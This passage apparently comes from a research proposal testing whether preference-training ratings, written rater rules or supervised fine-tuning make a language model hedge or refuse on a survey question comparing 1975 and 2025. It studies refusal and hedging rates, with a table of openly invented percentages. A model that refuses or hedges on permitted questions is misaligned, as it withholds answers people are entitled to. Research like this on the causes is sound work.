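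Every checkpoint would then answer the Ipsos question in English, French and Korean, using the translations the original respondents saw. Each would answer in both formats, with several added wordings, both option orders and no system prompt. Two speakers of each language would code every open-ended answer as a refusal, a hedged answer, a verdict for 1975 or a verdict for 2025. With 200 open-ended answers per language, the SFT checkpoint and the five preference runs would produce 3,600 answers to code for each set of seeds. The base model could answer the question too, but it would need sample questions in its prompt to respond in the right form, so its results would be less comparable.

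### What the results would mean

The main measure is the share of hedged answers in a run minus the share in the coin-toss run. Comparing a run only with the SFT checkpoint would also count any side effects of further training, which occur in the coin-toss run too. The shares of hedged answers in the table are made up to illustrate three possible outcomes.

| Checkpoint | Raters' own taste causes hedging | SFT causes hedging | A written rule causes hedging |
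| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After SFT | 40% | 90% | 40% |
| Labels favour hedging | 85% | 96% | 85% |
| Coin-toss labels | 42% | 90% | 42% |
| Labels penalise hedging | 8% | 45% | 8% |
| Real raters, own taste | 75% | 91% | 44% |
| Real raters, written rule | 80% | 92% | 78% |

In the first outcome, raters who follow their own taste raise hedging by 33 points compared with the coin toss. If runs that differ only in their random seed vary by just a few points, that would be strong evidence that ratings caused the increase. In the third outcome, the same raters have almost no effect without the rule, so the company's instructions are responsible, even though they reach the model through ratings. A rule can also act after training, through a system prompt. If hedging appeared only when the researchers added that prompt, the ratings would not be the cause.

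The second outcome points to SFT as the cause, because the model already hedges 90% of the time before preference training, and training on real ratings barely changes that. But a rate that high leaves little room for an increase, so it might hide a preference for hedging among raters. The researchers should therefore repeat the experiment after removing hedged answers from the SFT examples. If hedging then stays low in the run based on raters' own taste, SFT was the cause. If it rises to 75%, either SFT or preference training could produce hedging on its own.

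The real results should list refusals separately from hedged answers. Suppose hedged answers rise from 40% to 75% while refusals fall from 40% to 5%. The share of committed answers is still 20%, so training on the ratings has made the model more likely to discuss the question but no less likely to take a side. Counting refusals and hedged answers together would hide this change, because their total stays at 80%.

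To test whether ratings moved the model away from public opinion, the researchers would measure how far each run's forced-choice answers are from the American survey distribution. If the distance is larger after training on real ratings than after the coin toss, ratings widened the gap. The researchers should also compare how often the model picks 1975 and 2025 when it commits to an answer, because ratings could increase hedging without changing which era the model favours.

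The experiment would probably overstate the effect of ratings in commercial training, because every pair contrasts an answer that hedges with one that takes a side, and such pairs are rare in ordinary preference data. Repeating it with pairs of the SFT checkpoint's own answers would show how much of the effect remains when raters see only what the model would normally write.
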